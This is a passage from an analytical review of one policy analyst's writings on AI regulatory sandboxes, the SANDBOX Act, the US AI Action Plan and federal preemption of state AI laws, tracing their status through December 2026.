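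There is still little experience to show whether companies will join AI sandboxes. In the European Parliament briefing *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Marcelin (2026) cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain had a working one. Five other countries were building one, four intended to, and 16 had announced no plans. Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems, and in December 2025 the Spanish authority used the experience to publish guidelines for companies.

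Every EU country was supposed to have a sandbox by 2 August 2026, but the EU has since moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to the Council of the EU's June 2026 announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) explains that the change is part of a law of 8 July 2026, which also delays some duties for high-risk systems. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, so a company in a country that waits until the deadline to open its sandbox would have only four months to use it before having to comply. The law firm CMS adds that the EU's AI Office may now open its own sandbox.

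Common rules for running the sandboxes have also been slow to arrive. Nabil expected these rules to determine who could enter the sandboxes. The Commission published a draft in December 2025, and the European Data Protection Supervisor commented on it the following March (EDPS, 2026). In August 2026, ACT | The App Association's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) still advised companies to keep watching for the rules.

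### The case against AI sandboxes

Many of the academic objections to AI sandboxes appear in the journal issue that Ruschemeier introduced in December 2025. The law scholar Deirdre Ahern, for example, expects the EU's sandboxes to need a great deal of regulators' time, partly because officials must assess risks to fundamental rights as well as technical faults. Marcelin cites a World Bank warning that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

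Nabil accepted that regulators could supervise only a few projects at once. He suggested "innovation hubs", offices that give companies informal advice, as a cheaper way to help the rest. But he didn't estimate what a sandbox costs, which is odd for work from a taxpayers' foundation. His plan for a general sandbox and several specialised ones would also need more staff.

The evidence from finance is another weak point. Marcelin mentions studies suggesting that financial sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and raised investment. These studies give Nabil some support, but regulators tend to admit promising firms, which might have attracted investors anyway. Armando Guio Español and Pascal Koenig, who contributed to the journal issue, point out that most assessments measure success by innovation and market access, which are hard to define. Such measures may provide little evidence of whether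 regulators learned anything or customers were safe.

Nabil repeated a British government claim that more than 800 companies had received advice through the UK's financial sandbox and reached the market about 40 percent faster. He counted only 150 participants himself, so the government's figure probably includes firms that received only advice. He concluded that well-designed sandboxes had been effective, but neither the article nor his 2022 study has enough evidence on results to support this.

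Nabil dealt better with the danger that regulators become too close to the companies they supervise. The economist Antonella Zarra warns of this, and of sandboxes that are "innovation theatre", with much publicity and little effect. Nabil's selection criteria and time limits would help limit favouritism, and he repeatedly urged governments to use what they learned from sandboxes to change the rules.

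Ruschemeier would exclude the biggest technology companies from sandboxes, while Nabil wanted a mix of large and small firms so that regulators could see how the rules affected each. His reason is sensible, but a regulator could study large companies without giving them exemptions. Ruschemeier lists Nabil's article among 16 works on sandboxes without discussing it. Other scholarly citations of his work are hard to find, so there is little sign that it has influenced the academic debate.

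### Trade and data transfers

Trade is a minor topic in Nabil's work from these years. In October 2023 he wrote an opinion article for *The Hill* about the privacy challenges facing a new EU-US data agreement. The agreement lets American companies that accept its privacy rules receive personal data from the EU, whose highest court had struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020. In January 2024 he wrote another opinion article, against protectionism. In his work on AI, he discusses trade mainly as a reason for governments to cooperate. He wanted them to align technical standards and sign agreements recognising each other's sandboxes, as he had earlier proposed for American states. He knew of no government that had done this for AI. In the 2024 article he wrote that the differences between European and American rules would make such agreements harder to reach, but also more useful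 to companies that had to follow both.

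## Assessing US federal AI proposals, 2025 to 2026

In February 2025 the second Trump administration asked the public what its planned AI Action Plan should contain. In *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused U.S. Approach to AI Governance*, his 15 March reply to OSTP, Nabil (2025) gave much the same advice he had given the office in July 2023. He recommended that Congress write general AI principles into law, that existing regulators apply them to particular uses, and that a central body look out for new risks. He still preferred the British model to the EU's.

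He also warned the administration and Republicans in Congress that if they treated every AI rule as harmful and the absence of rules as progress, states would fill the gap with conflicting laws, and AI might be easier to misuse.

He recommended that American AI sandboxes admit foreign companies, and again called for reciprocal sandbox agreements, this time naming France, Germany, Switzerland and Britain as possible partners. He also thought the United States had too little influence in the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, where governments work out shared norms for the technology.

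He had corrected his mistake about the votes that the AI Act needed. But eight months after the EU had published the final law, he still took his description of the Act's risk classes, including the article numbers, from the 2021 draft.

A bigger problem is his advice to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. One developer may sell the same general-purpose model to banks, hospitals and schools. If the model has a dangerous fault, each regulator can deal with it only in its own industry, and perhaps none has authority over the developer. Nabil's central body could tell Congress about the fault, but Congress would still have to give someone the power to act.

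### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its 28-page AI Action Plan in July 2025. In the National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *The New U.S. AI Action Plan’s Missed Opportunity*, Nabil welcomed the plan's emphasis on innovation and its support for sandboxes, but criticized it for giving little explanation of how they would work. He accepted that an action plan might not be the place for detail, but thought this one lacked even basic design principles.

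As an analyst at a taxpayers' foundation, Nabil also worried about the plan's heavy reliance on subsidies, incentives and public-private partnerships for chip factories and data centres. He thought that, without safeguards, these could waste public funds or favour industries with political support.

Nabil also complained that American AI policy changed too much with each administration. He claimed that other G7 countries had kept their AI rules fairly steady when governments changed, but gave no examples. The plan gave less weight to recent work on AI risk and safety and left out the OECD and the Global Partnership, where he had asked for more American involvement. His concern for this safety work is a little surprising after his dismissive comments in July 2023, though he did not say which parts he wanted to keep.

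Nabil thought diplomacy was the weakest part of the plan, which aimed to export American AI, from chips to software, to every country willing to join an American alliance. He expected that countries treated mainly as markets would eventually try to depend less on the United States, just as the United States had tried to depend less on China. He also thought Washington would find it hard to spread its technical standards while withdrawing from international organisations that discuss them.

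The plan told OSTP to collect evidence about rules that hinder AI, and OSTP asked the public for help that September. In *Building a Coherent U.S. Approach to AI Governance*, Nabil (2025) answered that many approval procedures assume a product stays the same after approval, while an AI system may change with every update. He wanted regulators to check such systems throughout their life cycles. He also criticised agencies for relying on informal guidance, which companies cannot safely plan around because agencies can withdraw it without notice. But he did not name any regulations to repeal or rewrite, which made his answer less useful to an office looking for examples.

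In January 2026 Nabil took his complaint about missing detail to Congress. A House subcommittee had questioned OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, about the plan on 14 January. The hearing's charter, the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), says the hearing would help the committee prepare to renew the National AI Initiative Act, a law on federal AI research and coordination. Nabil's letter of 15 January, the National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), argued that programmes run through OSTP were fragile because the office has a small budget, no regulatory power of its own and priorities that change with its leaders. He asked Congress to give sandboxes and shared research facilities a basis in law.

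He made the same request for the government's growing work on AI evaluations, which test what a system can do and how it fails. If a federal laboratory reports that a model gives dangerous advice, customers might drop the model as if a regulator had condemned it. But the laboratory has no power to regulate, and the developer may have no way to challenge a mistake. Nabil wanted the law to separate research and testing from enforcement and to provide a way to correct errors.

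### How waivers would work under the SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act on 10 September 2025. It would let companies apply to OSTP for waivers of federal rules that impede an AI product.

For example, a company might sell software that reads X-rays, and a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule might require a new review whenever the software changes. Under the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), the company would tell OSTP which rule it wanted waived, why, and how the benefits would outweigh the risks. OSTP would have 14 days to send the application to the FDA. The FDA would then have 90 days, with one possible 30-day extension, to weigh the benefits against risks to health and safety, damage to consumers' property, and unfair or deceptive practices. If the FDA missed the deadline, OSTP could assume it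 had no objection. If the FDA refused, the company could appeal to OSTP's director, who could approve the waiver after deciding the company had dealt with the FDA's concerns.

A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to four times. The director would have to approve each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement with the government. The company would have to report any harm within 72 hours and warn customers about the risks of a product still being tested. Customers would keep any existing right to sue for damages. The bill covers agencies' rules and guidance, including rules that Congress has ordered them to make, but not the statutes themselves.

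### Nabil's objections and proposed changes

In his brief of 15 October 2025, *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act*, Nabil supported AI sandboxes but raised five objections to the bill and proposed a change to address each.

| Nabil's objection | What the bill provides | His proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Its purpose is mainly jobs and growth | It aims to encourage AI development, innovation, jobs and economic opportunities | Make regulatory learning and reform the purpose |
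| OSTP has too much control | Agencies decide first, and OSTP hears appeals | Create several sandboxes that fit each sector's regulators |
| Waivers are too broad and last up to twelve years | Companies can seek relief from almost any agency rule, for up to ten years | Waive only rules that seriously obstruct a test, for one to two years |
| It has no clear criteria for choosing companies | Applicants need a US-based business, and OSTP must publish its criteria for assessing risk | Publish entry and selection criteria, and favour tests that would teach regulators most |
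| Test results do not lead to general reform | OSTP sends Congress a yearly list of rules to amend or repeal, with a faster procedure for voting on it | Hold regular reviews that feed into agencies' own rules |

The twelve-year figure is wrong, because the whole programme would end after twelve years but a single waiver could last only ten. That is still about five times as long as the tests Nabil wanted. He proposed one to two years, which regulators could adjust by a few months, and noted that most financial sandboxes allow between six months and two years. The bill's initial two-year term would fit his limit, so his disagreement is with the renewals.

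His limit does not solve the problem in his 2024 plan, because a test may still end long before the agency changes the rule. Renewals would give the agency more time but would also prolong the regulatory privilege of the company in the sandbox.

The bill gives OSTP more power than Nabil mentioned. The director could apply for a waiver without any company asking for one. If an agency refused, the director would reply in writing to its concerns and then, apparently, decide whether that reply was good enough. But any company could apply to use a waiver the director had obtained this way, which would reduce regulatory privilege because competitors could get the same relief. The brief does not discuss either point.

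Nabil was right that the bill gives little weight to what regulators might learn. An applicant could point to any one of several benefits, including greater efficiency in its own business, and agencies would not have to consider whether the test would teach them anything. He thought the yearly list for Congress was too slow and too political. It is also one-sided, since it mainly covers rules that companies have safely done without. OSTP would have to tell Congress about any harm, but the bill has no similar procedure for making a rule stricter.

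### The case for the bill

Cruz and his supporters saw the sandbox mainly as a way to help American companies grow. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules* (2025), he said it would give entrepreneurs "room to breathe, to build, to compete" within limits that protected safety. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* presents the bill as a first step towards light regulation. Competition with China was a large part of the argument, both in the committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework*, a collection of endorsements, and in the R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, a commentary from a free-market think tank.

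Cruz also denied that the bill would put AI companies above the law. He said in remarks reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that conduct that is illegal without AI would remain illegal with it. That is true of laws the waiver does not cover, but the waiver would let a company do what a rule otherwise forbids and protect it from criminal and civil enforcement of that rule.

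The bill's best feature may be its single application, which addresses the problem of divided regulators that Nabil stressed in 2022. A company would apply once, and every agency whose rules were involved would have to answer by a deadline. Separate sandboxes for each sector could bring the problem back for products that cross sectors. Nabil recognised this difficulty in finance, where he wanted several regulators to run a sandbox together, but he did not explain who would settle their disagreements.

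Nabil wanted to amend the bill. In a letter of 20 October to Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, Nabil (2025) praised Cruz for introducing it and enclosed his brief as a way to improve it. Other critics wanted to stop the bill, including NCLC, a consumer-law organisation that joined a letter opposing it.

### How far his view had changed

The brief recommends "multiple sector-specific" sandboxes instead of a central one, as do Nabil's October 2025 comments to OSTP. His 2024 article had recommended both general and specialised sandboxes, but he had probably changed only his emphasis, because he was responding to a bill that put one office in charge of everything. His March 2025 comments had asked for both kinds, and his January 2026 letter supported single-sector and cross-agency sandboxes. The letter does not quite repeat his 2024 proposal, since a cross-agency sandbox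 need not be open to every industry.

His view on how long tests should last did change a little. In 2022 he opposed fixed limits, and in 2024 he wanted regulators to choose the period within a recommended range. By 2025 he proposed one to two years, with only a few months left to regulators' discretion. He probably thought a firm limit mattered more after seeing a bill that allowed ten years. He had criticised the EU's sandboxes for offering too little relief and now criticised Cruz's for offering too much. These positions are compatible because in both cases he wanted enough relief to test a questionable rule, followed by a change in the rule for everyone.

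### Preemption of state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Congress can preempt, or override, state laws, but it had not passed a general AI law that did so. The order instead told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state rules on what AI systems produce, and asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national standard for AI reporting.

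Nabil responded the next day in *Three Issues with the Trump Administration's Proposed Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). He objected first that the order treated all state AI laws alike. Some laws set general requirements, such as impact assessments, because Congress has set none. Others apply to fields that states have long regulated, such as New York City's audits of hiring software or California's guidance on insurance. Courts are especially reluctant to find that federal action overrides state law in those fields.

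He also doubted that the agencies had the powers the order relied on. An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, and an agency can do so only with authority from Congress. He thought the FTC's theory was untested and likely to face First Amendment challenges, and that the FCC had no clear mandate over AI. The threat to withhold grants might violate the Supreme Court's limits on using federal money to coerce states.

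His last objection was that the order contained no federal standards to replace the state laws it targeted. Removing those laws would reduce companies' duties but still leave the country without a national system for AI. This is his strongest objection on policy grounds, though an administration that considers the state laws harmful might prefer no rules to those laws.

Nabil overstated the order's scope when he wrote that the administration wanted to stop states from adopting any AI rules. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* points out that, according to the signed order, the administration does not intend to preempt state laws on children's safety, data centres and some other subjects. An earlier leaked draft did not explicitly include these exceptions. Nabil calls the order a draft in places, so he may have written part of the article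 before he saw the final text.

Nabil wanted Congress to set national standards for risk assessment, documentation and transparency, and to preempt state laws that conflicted with them. States would keep their rules on AI in fields such as hiring, housing and insurance unless Congress clearly decided otherwise. In his 2022 articles on privacy, he had also called for a federal law that would override state ones.

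His distinction between the two kinds of state law is hard to apply. He classed Colorado's 2024 AI law as a general one, but it covered decisions about jobs, housing and insurance, the fields he wanted to leave to the states. His plan would also help companies less than it first appears, because a firm selling hiring software across the country would have one federal standard for its paperwork but could still face different hiring rules in each state.

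### Children's safety, app stores and antitrust

Nabil continued to write about other technology policy during this period, according to the National Taxpayers Union's list of his work. In December 2025, he wrote to Congress about the Kids Online Safety Act, arguing that a new draft defined "harm" more narrowly but left questions about compliance and privacy unanswered. The same month, he published a critique of the App Store Freedom Act, arguing that it would force companies to open their systems to one another without adequate safeguards. His antitrust work included an article on a September 2025 court ruling about Google and a February 2026 article on a proposed deal between Netflix and Warner Bros. He assessed the deal by the consumer welfare standard, which judges a merger by its effects on consumers.

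### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

The SANDBOX Act has made no visible progress as of early December 2026. In June, AIP's *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act*, a page that tracks the bill, listed no cosponsors and no action since its introduction. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

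The idea of a federal AI sandbox has outlasted the bill's momentum. PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) reported in August that civil rights, labour and consumer groups wanted the Senate to remove AI sandbox provisions from a separate bill on digital assets. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, a 22 September report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, still treated Cruz's bill as a serious threat to federal regulation.

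Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI rules either. In March 2026 the White House asked it for one, in a four-page framework that Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* called thin on details. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the agency had no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Nabil had made much the same argument. Colorado had already replaced its law in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits against it by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, so those lawsuits did not test the legal argument.

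Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Their talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

The House proposal came closer to Nabil's approach. Its sponsors were Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican subcommittee chair to whom Nabil had addressed his January letter. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that they had released a draft in June that would preempt state laws for three years. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use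 AI. This resembles the division Nabil had proposed, but there is no evidence that he influenced it.

Democrats will control the House from January 2027, and Trahan now wants the bill to set only a minimum standard, so that states could keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. That would avoid the lack of rules that Nabil feared, but companies might still face different duties in different states.
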